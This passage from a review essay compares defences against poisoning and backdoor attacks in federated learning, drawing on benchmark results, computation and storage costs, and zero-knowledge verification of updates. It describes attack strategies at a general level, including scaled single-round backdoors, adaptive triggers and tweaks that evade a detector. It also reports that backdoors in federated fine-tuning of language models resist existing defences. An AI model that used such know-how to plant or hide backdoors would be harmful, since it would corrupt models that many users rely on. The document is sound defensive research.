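*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors, under conditions closer to training on phones. Each round, the server randomly draws 10 of 100 clients for CIFAR-10, or 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. A tenth of all clients are malicious, and the attack starts only after the model has been trained. The server has no clean data, which rules out FLTrust.

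They compared two ways of planting the same backdoor. In the repeated attack, malicious clients send poisoned updates whenever the server selects them, for 300 rounds. In the single-round attack, they all send scaled-up poisoned updates in the same round. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Defence | Repeated attack | Single-round attack |
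|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 99% |
| Median | 60% | 50% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 0% |
| RLR | 11% | 0% |

The trimmed mean stopped the single-round attack almost completely but made the repeated attack more successful than it was with no defence. Krum did the opposite, except on FEMNIST, where it stopped both attacks. Dao and colleagues explain that the repeated attack's updates differ only slightly from honest ones, so a trimmed mean removes little of their influence. The single-round attack's scaled-up updates stand out, but they also lie close to one another, and Krum looks for an update with close neighbours. Operators can't choose which attack they face, so a defence is of little use unless it works against both.

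RLR ("robust learning rate"), which reverses changes that appear malicious, is the only defence that qualifies. Its 11% is an average over the last 30 rounds, and the repeated attack's success rate against it peaked at 100%. An operator who stopped training at that peak would have had a fully backdoored model.

No aggregation rule reliably stopped the two attacks whose triggers the attacker tunes to the current model. The stronger one, IBA, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against every defence in the table except RLR, against which it succeeded 61% of the time. But IBA's trigger worked up to 60% of the time before anyone had sent a poisoned update. Some of its success therefore comes from ordinary weaknesses in image classifiers, which no defence against poisoned updates can be expected to fix.

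BackFed's results for detectors contradict FLPoison's. In FLPoison, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 18% of the time on average against FLAME. In BackFed, the repeated attack succeeded 84% of the time against FLAME, compared with 58% when updates were averaged without a defence. FLAME missed nearly nine in ten malicious updates, and only 4% of the updates it flagged were malicious. If updates had been flagged at random, at least 10% of those flagged would have been malicious on average, because every round counted towards this figure had at least one malicious update among its ten.

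Several differences could explain the gap. FLAME looks for a majority group among the updates, which should be easier when all clients take part than when the server receives updates from only ten non-IID clients at a time. The FLPoison average also includes two attacks that barely worked on CIFAR-10 regardless of the defence. BackFed's conditions are closer to cross-device training and FLPoison's to cross-silo training, so each result may be right for its own setting.

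Multi-Krum was the best detector in BackFed, catching 83% of malicious updates in the repeated attack and reducing the attack's success rate to 12%. However, Dao and colleagues told the server exactly how many updates were malicious in each round, which no real operator would know. They write that Multi-Krum reduced the success rates of all three simpler attacks to below 20%, but their table gives 35% for one of them. Against IBA, the backdoor worked every time even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of malicious updates.

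Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code behind earlier papers. One attack's official code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Another paper's version of DeepSight miscalculated the distances between groups of updates, so it missed attackers it might otherwise have caught. A third paper trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. Some reported failures of defences may therefore be due to programming errors.

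### Easy datasets and hard ones

Khan and colleagues reviewed how designers tested their defences in 50 papers. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, about half used IID data, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or wrong labels. Only 24% tested cross-device training. These choices all tend to make a defence look better than it is.

To measure the effect, the team retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. Two of its members, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, designed DnC and one of the attacks in the tests, so the team isn't entirely neutral, but it did not test DnC.

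An untargeted attack tailored to the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. The attack could do little on MNIST because the digits were so easy to learn, so an experimenter who used only that dataset would have wrongly concluded that the trimmed mean had solved the problem.

The training algorithm also affected the results. In FedRecover's original tests, clients took one step per round, and the attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this to 96%. That fall is slightly larger than the "less than 1%" they give elsewhere. Faster training gives the attacker fewer rounds to act. Testing with a slow algorithm may therefore make a defence look worse than it is, and gains from faster training can be mistaken for the defence's effect.

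Even the term "non-IID" covers very different conditions. Experimenters often divide a balanced dataset unevenly among simulated clients, and Khan and colleagues compared the two usual ways of doing so. The first sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients in the same group then have nearly identical data, and almost all clients have some examples of every class. The second draws a separate random mixture of classes for each client, so clients differ in both the amount and the kind of data they hold, as real ones do.

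On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 84% to 75% as the first kind of split became more uneven. With the second kind, it fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack brought it down to 51%. The FLTrust and FedRecover papers both used the first kind, so their tests on non-IID data were probably milder than the label suggests.

On slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients, so its false negative rate was 100%. Khan and colleagues suggest that differences in people's handwriting make honest updates vary more, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

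FedRecover also did worse on harder data. On MNIST, it raised the model's accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, close to the original 92%. It ended 11 percentage points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. It failed to recover fully on these two datasets even when nobody had attacked the original training, so the shortfall comes at least partly from errors in FedRecover's estimates.

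Mistakes in the list of attackers, which had mattered little in most of the designers' tests, did more harm on FEMNIST. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, the recovered model reached only 67%, compared with 82% before the attack. More rounds of real training at the start raised this to 70%.

They also questioned whether FedRecover saves anything. In one test, clients did real training in only 40 rounds, 20% of the total, and the recovered model reached about 76% accuracy. Retraining from scratch for 40 rounds reached about 80% and didn't require storing every client's past updates. FedRecover's designers had compared it with retraining for the full number of rounds, which requires much more client training.

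### Attackers who know the defence

Almost none of the results so far involve an attacker who has studied the particular defence in use. Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically against FLDetector and tried it in 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and share of malicious clients. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of the 32 and at least some in ten more. (Their text says that it missed some in all cases but one, while their table shows two exceptions.)

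On MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, FLDetector missed all 20 attackers and removed 45% of the honest clients when clients took one step per round. This left 44 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%, so in this case the system would have been safer without the detector. The problem did not appear in the designers' MNIST results or in Khan and colleagues' own test with an attack that was not adapted to FLDetector.

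Aggregation rules have performed no better. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studied systems in which clients protect their privacy by adding random noise to what they send. It tested attacks adapted to the robust aggregation rules in use, on three datasets and with three such privacy methods. The attacks either prevented training from converging or greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

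Some newer attacks do a lot of damage even when the attacker doesn't know the defence. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested one such attack, PoisonedFL, against eight defences and the plain mean on five datasets, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. In 29 of the 45 cases, the final model was about as accurate as random guessing, or worse. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 3% to 89% with both FLTrust and FLAME, from 2% to 75% with Multi-Krum, and from 3% to 88% with FLCert. FLCert's security proof covers only a small number of malicious clients, so this result doesn't contradict it.

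The three then designed a detector for the most distinctive feature of their own attack, PoisonedFL, but a small change to the attack let it evade the detector with little loss of effect. This test strongly favoured the defence, because the people who built the detector already knew exactly what to look for.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) assumed weaker attackers in *XFED*. The malicious clients knew nothing about the defence, saw no other client's update and never communicated with each other, as might happen if the same malware infected many phones. They tested nine defences and the plain mean on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. The table shows how much the more damaging of XFED's two versions reduced accuracy across eight set-ups.

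| Defence | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 points | 81 points |
| FLAME | 44 points | 79 points |
| FoolsGold | 5 points | 56 points |
| Trimmed mean | 12 points | 51 points |
| Median | 12 points | 36 points |
| Multi-Krum | 10 points | 22 points |
| FLTrust | 2 points | 9 points |

FLAME, one of the best defences in FLPoison, gave almost no protection here. On MNIST, accuracy with FLAME fell from 93% to 14%, the same as with the mean. Multi-Krum was the best defence that needs no clean data, although it hardly improved on the mean against the untargeted attacks in FLPoison. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when the operator has a root dataset, and Multi-Krum otherwise, if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. They also confirmed FLTrust's main weakness, its sensitivity to a biased root dataset. On customer purchase records, giving one class too much weight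 in that dataset lowered accuracy from 74% to 62%.

Two results for FLTrust are very hard to reconcile. Mouri and colleagues found that PoisonedFL reduced FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST by 7 percentage points, whereas Xie and colleagues had reported a loss of about 85 points for the same attack, defence and dataset. The data were IID in one study and non-IID in the other. Xie and colleagues also had the server draw a tenth of the clients each round from a population of more than a thousand, while Mouri and colleagues used every client in every round. The two teams also had opposite incentives, since PoisonedFL was Xie and colleagues' own attack and a competitor to Mouri and colleagues' attack. Someone without a stake in either attack would need to rerun both set-ups to find the cause.

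The ranking of defences also depends on which attacks an experimenter includes. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a new detector and describes the older aggregation rules it compares as "strongly attack-dependent". On CIFAR-10, Bulyan did well against one attack and much worse against several others. The plain mean was competitive under an attack designed to evade robust rules. An experimenter could therefore report accurate results and still make almost any of the older rules look good or bad by choosing which attacks to include.

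### Few tests on language models

The benchmarks above provide much more evidence about small image classifiers than about language models. BackFed supports next-word prediction and tweet sentiment classification, but its main results tables cover only images, and all its models have fewer than 20 million parameters. Ye and colleagues found the older defences of little use on a Llama 2 model 350 times that size.

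*FedGraph* (2026) also found that current backdoor attacks on language models remain highly effective when several organisations fine-tune a model together, and that existing federated learning defences are of limited help. It argues that honest clients' updates are spread out because their data differ, while malicious clients' updates cluster because they share a goal. FoolsGold relies on the same assumption. If it holds, it would explain why a rule that favours close neighbours performs badly.

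Both studies also propose their own defences, so the researchers had some reason to show the older ones failing. For fine-tuning large language models, there seems to be no equivalent of FLPoison, in which researchers with no defence to promote tested many defences under the same conditions.

### Clients and classes behind the average

Nearly all the figures in this section are averages over a shared test set, which can hide harm to individual clients. Of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 4% measured performance client by client.

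Khan and colleagues measured accuracy for individual clients using the trimmed mean on FEMNIST. Without an attack, the shared model's overall accuracy was 82%, and individual clients were scattered around that figure. Under attack, overall accuracy was 66%, and most clients fell below it. FedRecover raised overall accuracy to 74%, but most clients were again below the average when the list of attackers contained errors. When half the attackers were missed and half the honest clients were wrongly removed, every client's accuracy was below 66%, the overall figure under attack.

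Rare classes can suffer in the same way. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 examples in nine of the ten classes and attacked a model that used the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48%, slightly above the 43% they got under attack with balanced data, but the common class dominated the 48% figure. The model still recognised 64% of that class's images, compared with an average of about 23% for the other nine classes. If the rare classes were rare diseases, the model would be nearly useless to a hospital that treated them, and the overall accuracy would not show this.

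## Measured costs in computation, data and privacy

A defence burdens the operator in every round, even when nobody attacks. It may take server time, require stored updates or clean data, make the model less accurate, or prevent the use of secure aggregation. A consortium of ten hospitals can handle almost any computation but may struggle to collect clean data. A keyboard company may have plenty of computers but have promised its users never to look at an individual phone's update.

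### Server computation

To compute the mean, the server reads d parameters from each of n clients, so the time grows in proportion to dn. The time for clipping grows at the same rate because the server measures each update separately. Zhang and colleagues also give dn for the median, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues give dn log n in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). Both can be right, because sorting all the values of each parameter takes dn log n time, but a server can find the middle value in dn time without sorting the rest.

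Krum, Bulyan and FLAME compare every pair of clients. With n clients, that makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, each covering d parameters, so the time grows with dn². The table shows the difference for a model with a million parameters.

| Clients | Values the mean adds up | Differences Krum computes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 45 million | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 500 billion | 500 |

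Going from 10 to 1,000 clients makes computing the mean 100 times slower and Krum, which compares updates in pairs, about 11,000 times slower. Pairwise comparison therefore takes little computation for a few hospitals but a lot for thousands of phones.

Growth rates leave out the amount of work in each step, which can matter more than the number of clients. Zhang and colleagues timed the defences in FLPoison while training a small digit classifier on IID data for 300 rounds.

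| Defence | Time as a multiple of the mean's |
|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, median, geometric median | 15 to 53 |
| Auror | 194 |
| DnC | 735 |
| FoolsGold | 1,634 |
| DeepSight | 1,710,000 |

Computation time grows as dn for both the median and Auror, but Auror takes much longer because it runs a clustering algorithm on every parameter instead of finding a middle value. DeepSight extracts three kinds of pattern from the updates, clusters them repeatedly and tests models on up to 20,000 random inputs. Zhang and colleagues single out FLAME and FLTrust as effective defences with shorter running times, although FLTrust's server must also train on its root dataset in every round.

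A defence that takes many times longer than the mean can still be fast, because the mean takes so little time to compute. If the mean took a tenth of a millisecond, FoolsGold would take about a sixth of a second, which is negligible, but DeepSight would take nearly three minutes. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Japanese Gboard model, DeepSight would add about six days to a 38-day training run.

Certified defences also slow down the finished model's predictions. The voting ensemble of Cao, Jia and Gong ran 500 models for each prediction, and CRFL ran 1,000 noisy copies of one model. That may be acceptable for a hospital scan, but a phone keyboard would have to repeat the process for every word it suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues also list client memory use as a drawback of certified defences, because it grows with the number of models.

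### Accuracy lost without an attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained with different defences on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data and 1,000 clients.

| Defence | Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | Preprocessing | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Aggregation rule | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Aggregation rule | 86.2% |
| DnC | Detection | 86.1% |
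| Geometric median (RFA) | Aggregation rule | 84.6% |
| Median | Aggregation rule | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | Aggregation rule | 81.1% |
| Voting ensemble | Model-based | 74.2% |
| CRFL | Model-based | 64.1% |
| Krum | Aggregation rule | 46.9% |

The comparison dates from 2021 and covers one dataset, so gaps of half a point mean little, but Krum's loss of 40 points is large enough to matter. With 1,000 clients, each holds about 50 training pictures on average, and Krum bases each step on one client's update. Multi-Krum, which averages many updates, lost almost nothing. A rule that reduces updates to plus and minus signs and takes a majority vote did worse than Krum, at 35.1%.

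The trimmed mean's perfect score may be misleading. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a version that drops as many values from each end as there are malicious clients. With no malicious clients, it might have dropped nothing, which would make it identical to the mean. An operator doesn't know when nobody is attacking, so has to trim anyway. In the FLTrust designers' test on the same dataset without an attack, the trimmed mean lost 8 points and Krum lost 38, which is close to Krum's result here.

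The certified defences lost 12 and 22 points of accuracy in ordinary use. In the voting ensemble, each model learns from only a small group of clients, and CRFL adds noise to the model's parameters. Operators currently give up a good deal of accuracy to get a guarantee against every possible update, or against backdoors up to a certain size.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also list 86.6% for Ditto, presumably because Ditto leaves the training of the shared model unchanged.

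### Storage and communication

FedRecover needs every client's update from every round. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store the updates from one training run of 1,000 rounds on MNIST. If all 100 clients took part in each round, that is about 2 MB per update. The Japanese Gboard model was trained with 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds, so at the same size per update, the server would have to store about 39 TB. It would also have to keep these updates, which can reveal what people typed, for as long as the model might need repair.

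Detectors that use history need less storage. At 2 MB per update, FLDetector would need 2 GB to store ten rounds of updates from 100 clients. FoolsGold keeps one running total per client, which would take up 200 MB for 100 clients and 2 TB for a million phones. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum store nothing between rounds.

FedRecover's stored updates are supposed to save communication with clients. The minimum number of rounds in which clients must train again is

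T₁ + (T − T₁ − T₂) / c + T₂

where T is the total number of rounds, T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of rounds of real training at the start and end, and the server requests real updates every c rounds in between. In the designers' main test, this gives 20 + 1,975 / 10 + 5, or about 223 of 2,000 rounds. That is 11% of the original work, which fits the 88% saving they reported once a few extra requests for unusual estimates are included.

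Retraining from scratch for the same number of rounds can do better than using stored updates, as it did in Khan and colleagues' benchmark. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with federated averaging, they found that the two methods did equally well. The stored updates gave no benefit in any of these cases, but they may still be useful when training converges slowly, as it did in the designers' experiments.

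Most aggregation rules and detectors need no extra communication, because they work on updates that the server already has. The geometric median is an exception under secure aggregation, because each new estimate requires another secure sum. Three estimates would roughly triple what each client uploads. The voting ensemble multiplies the clients' training work. With 500 models, each trained by a group of ten from 1,000 clients, each client trains five models on average instead of one.

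### Clean data and individual updates

FLTrust, GuardFed and the two rules that test the model with and without each update need clean data at the server. Khan and colleagues add two re-weighting methods to this list, Sageflow and SmartFL. Cronus needs a public dataset on which its clients' models can make predictions. Some repair methods also need data, such as the 1,000 examples Ye and colleagues used to restore a language model's safety training.

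A root dataset is usually harder to make representative than to make large enough. FLTrust worked with 100 examples, which a few people could label in a day. But a keyboard company's staff can't easily write 100 messages that resemble those of millions of users, and the company can't read the users' messages to check. Newer detectors avoid the root dataset by making other assumptions. For example, EnCAgg assumes that a few clients are known to be honest, and GShield assumes that some early rounds have no attackers.

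The table shows what defences from each family need, and whether they could run if the server saw only sums of updates.

| Defence | Family | Clean data | Past updates | Could run on sums alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan | Aggregation rule | No | No | No |
| Geometric median | Aggregation rule | No | No | Yes, if clients report their weights honestly |
| Norm clipping | Preprocessing | No | No | Yes, if clients prove that they clipped |
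| Bucketing | Preprocessing | No | No | Yes, with one sum per bucket |
| Ditto, CRFL | Model-based | No | No | Yes |
| Voting ensemble | Model-based | No | No | Yes, with one sum per group |
| FedRecover | Model-based | No | Every round | No |
| FLTrust | Detection | Yes | No | No |
| FLDetector | Detection | No | Several rounds | No |
| FLAME | Detection | No | No | No |

Detection conflicts most with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that the server needs to score. Most aggregation rules have the same problem because they compare clients' values. Model-based defences are the most compatible with secure aggregation, apart from FedRecover.

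Khan and colleagues list FLCert, a successor to the voting ensemble, among the defences that need full access to updates. But if each group uses the ordinary mean, the server needs only the sum of each group's updates. The sum for a small group gives its clients little privacy. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) put the minimum number of clients for acceptable accuracy and privacy at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application. A group of ten is well below that, and the sum of a bucket of two would reveal a great deal about both clients.

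### How a server can check an update it cannot see

A client can prove to the server that its update is short enough without involving other clients, because the length depends only on that update. A median depends on every client's values, and Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) explain in *RoFL* that such rules would need general-purpose secure computation, whose overhead is prohibitive, so they concentrate on length limits.

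A client in RoFL sends a commitment to each parameter w, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later:

commitment = gʷ · hʳ

Here g and h are public, and r is the client's secret mask. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, clients A, B and C held 4, 7 and 2, with total masks of 15, −2 and −13. If the server multiplies their three commitments, the exponents add and the masks cancel, which leaves g¹³. The total, 13, is small enough for the server to find by searching.

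Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement about the hidden values is true without revealing anything else. To limit its update's length to B, the client commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than B². It must also prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrapped at 100, for example, a client could send 10, whose square would count as 0.

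Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a neater test. Every whole number that is not negative is the sum of four squares, so the client looks for whole numbers a₁ to a₄ such that

‖Δ‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² = B²

Suppose the update is (3, 1, 2) and its length may not exceed 5. The squares of its entries add up to 14, which is 11 below the squared limit of 25. The client can complete the proof because 11 is a sum of four squares, 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². If the update were too long, the difference would be negative and could not be written as a sum of squares. This test also needs a proof that the values are too small to wrap around.

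A valid proof shows that an update is short, but a short update can still be poisoned. Lycklama and colleagues found that a length limit stopped a single attacker from planting a backdoor in one round, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. A suitable limit also stopped repeated attacks on common inputs, with hardly any loss of accuracy. It was much less effective against backdoors on rare inputs, such as the pictures of Southwest planes.

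*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a much wider range of checks. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces and sends them to the other clients, who verify the proof together under the server's supervision. The server can impose any test of a single update that it can write as additions and multiplications with public settings. In principle, this might include comparing the update with a public reference, much as FLTrust does.

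### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, a client took 157 seconds on a powerful cloud machine, and 514 seconds on a weak one, to prove that its update of 262,000 parameters was within a length limit. The server took about 20 seconds to check each client's proof, so a round with 1,000 clients would take one such server more than five hours, though it could share the work among many machines. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update.

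In full training runs with 48 clients, the length check made rounds between 6 and 153 times slower than secure aggregation alone. The smallest slowdown was for a text model that already took a long time to train. Lycklama and colleagues shortened the rounds by compressing the updates. For one image model, this cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208 but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

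Lycklama and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of parameters, which works when the limit applies to each parameter separately. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of an attacker's parameters are over the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss all of them only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. They argue that an attack on fewer parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated, but Bell and colleagues, criticising another system that checks samples, point out that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few parameters by a large amount.

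Clients send much less data with ACORN because each client makes a single 256-bit commitment to its whole update instead of committing to each parameter. The table gives Bell and colleagues' figures for 262,144 parameters and 1,000 clients, when up to 5% of clients are malicious and up to 5% drop out.

| Method | Data per client | If an update is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | No check |
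| Secure aggregation alone | 1.0 MB | No check |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | Round fails |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Server removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | Round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | Server removes it |

EIFFeL's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, which explains the 240 GB figure. The EIFFeL paper reports only 2.4 seconds per round for digit recognition with 100 clients, so the method may still suit small groups. ACORN-detect's proofs add almost nothing to the upload, but a client on an ordinary laptop needs up to 80 seconds to produce them for 250,000 parameters.

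The last column of the table matters as much as the data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that if one invalid update makes a round fail, a malicious client can stop training by sending one every round. ACORN-robust avoids this but needs 9 to 13 message exchanges between server and clients, compared with three for Armadillo.

Fewer exchanges save time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. If a protocol can lose 10% of its clients in total, it can lose 3.3% in each of three exchanges but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine the server has to wait longer each time. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues found that Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per round and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341. ACORN's designers had not implemented the robust version, so Ma and colleagues estimated its client computation by counting operations. They left out its server's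 computation, which favours ACORN-robust.

Armadillo's privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the updates. Ma and colleagues argue that RoFL and ACORN-detect, whose designers claim privacy against a server that breaks the protocol, have no formal proof of that privacy once the checks on updates are included.

None of these systems comes close to handling a full language model. An Armadillo client needs about 15 seconds of computation for 16,000 parameters, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, one update to a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 74 days on a single processor core. Even if clients trained only a small add-on with four million parameters, each update would take about an hour. Ma and colleagues exclude such models from Armadillo's scope.

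Newer designs are meant to reduce the overhead of the proofs. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) focuses only on the length check. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties its proofs to the encrypted updates, so clients don't need separate commitments or a range proof for every parameter. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients rescale their updates to a fixed length and prove that they did so, which prevents an attacker from gaining influence by sending a longer update.

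Operators could also avoid much of the cryptography by trusting another organisation or secure hardware. ELSA (Rathee, 2023) splits the server's role between two servers in separate organisations. Checks then take fewer resources, as long as the two don't collude, but companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up this arrangement. Secure hardware, like that in Google's newest Gboard system, might be easier to deploy. It could in principle run a median or a detector on individual updates without showing them to the operator, provided that users trust the hardware.

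## Evidence from production-scale systems

Most benchmarks let the attacker control between 10% and 50% of the clients. Even 10% of a popular phone app's users would be millions of devices. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that no realistic attacker could control that many phones, and that defences needing little computation are enough against an attacker who controls fewer. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federated systems. They knew how such systems work, but their employer had an interest in the answer.

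### How many phones an attacker could control

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, and the attacker must also break into each phone's operating system to forge updates. The attacker could avoid buying phones by renting a network of hacked ones or hacking a popular app, but would still have to hide from malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training program. People with those skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach more than a tenth of all phones could probably control the server too, in which case no server-side defence would help.

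The practical limits of 0.1% of clients compromised for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning are judgements based on published surveys and expert discussions, not measurements. The price of a phone gives a rough way to check them.

| Share of clients | App with 1 billion users | App with 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million | 10 phones, $250 |
| 0.1% | 1 million phones, $25 million | 100 phones, $2,500 |
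| 1% | 10 million phones, $250 million | 1,000 phones, $25,000 |
| 25% | 250 million phones, $6.25 billion | 25,000 phones, $625,000 |

Judging by the last row, it is very unlikely that anyone controls a quarter of Gboard's users. But a government or a large competitor could afford $2.5 million, and controlling 1% of a small app's users would cost about as much as a car. The 0.01% limit therefore depends heavily on the size of the system.

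The argument also depends on the operator being able to keep out fake clients, which may cost far less than phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

### The plain mean with very few attackers

The simulations had 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 5,000 for the Purchase dataset of shopping records, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The server drew 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. In the data-poisoning attacks, malicious clients trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. In the new model-poisoning attack, they trained the model to make more mistakes, then scaled the update to do as much damage as the defence would allow. The plain mean sets no limit, so against it they could multiply the update by a number such as 10²⁰.

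The table shows the accuracy that the paper's introduction reports for the plain mean.

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column shows accuracy falling by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, which doesn't support Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even the plain mean is "highly robust" in practice. Elsewhere they call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system, because a competitor could profit from it.

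The figures are also inconsistent. The losses on FEMNIST are about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning in the paper's results section, but 10 and 2 in the introduction. For CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the result can't describe a fixed group of attackers.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Each run's score is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would keep its good score. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, with the plain mean, a single malicious client in a single round stops all further learning. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of clients is about three, and the server would pick one of them roughly once in 230 rounds. The scores for model poisoning may therefore mostly reflect how much the model learned before the server first picked a malicious client.

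This would happen much sooner with Gboard, which used 6,500 phones in each training round for its Japanese model. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, about 48% of rounds would include at least one, and at least one of the first ten rounds almost certainly would. The plain mean with no other check is therefore unsafe at that scale, even if attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues assume.

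### Clipping and limits on data

They make a much stronger case for defences that need little computation. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks by up to 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. One percent is a hundred times the share they consider practical for model poisoning, and the attackers knew the clipping limit. When 10% of clients were malicious, clipping did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR-10, although only the trimmed mean has a convergence proof.

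When 0.1% of clients attacked for 5,000 rounds, clipping lost up to 5 points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. Production training can last that long (the Japanese Gboard model took 3,000 rounds), so clipping may not be quite equivalent to the rules that need more computation. But the result doesn't show that Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean are safe over long runs, because a different attack might have used the small, steady pushes that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed.

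Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend defending against data poisoning by limiting how much data each client may use. A larger mislabelled dataset does more damage because it produces a longer update. In the tests above, each malicious FEMNIST client had 20,000 poisoned examples, while an honest client had about 20 on average. They consider 100 times the honest average a practical maximum and report negligible damage at that size, even with 10% of clients malicious. However, they say elsewhere that losses with the plain mean depend on the dataset.

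The server can't see how much data a phone holds, so the app would have to enforce the limit. That should work against data poisoning, where the attacker leaves the app intact. An attacker who can forge updates would ignore the limit, so an operator needs clipping as well.

### Backdoors and small groups

All these results concern untargeted attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues chose because they affect every user and are hard to notice. But backdoors can need very few attackers. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious participants out of 80,000 were enough to make a backdoor work half the time. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. The server in that test used no defence, and clipping might have stopped the attack, but clipping is weaker against backdoors on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues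 also acknowledge in their appendix that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their conclusion that low-overhead defences suffice therefore doesn't extend to backdoors.

For groups of organisations, they tested only data poisoning. They simulated 50 organisations, each with many users, and either spread the malicious users evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations. Neither arrangement had much effect, even with the plain mean. With 50 organisations, though, one bad member is only 2% of the group, compared with 10% in a group of ten.

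They dismissed model poisoning in groups of organisations such as banks and hospitals without testing it. They argued that members sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution if they attack a partner. An outsider would have to control a member's systems for a long time, whereas most data breaches are brief and only steal information. This argument is reasonable for dishonest members but less convincing for intruders, since some, such as ransomware gangs, alter the systems they break into. A phone app is protected because attackers control only a small share of the devices, but this protection is lost in a group where one hospital in ten is compromised.

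### Larger populations

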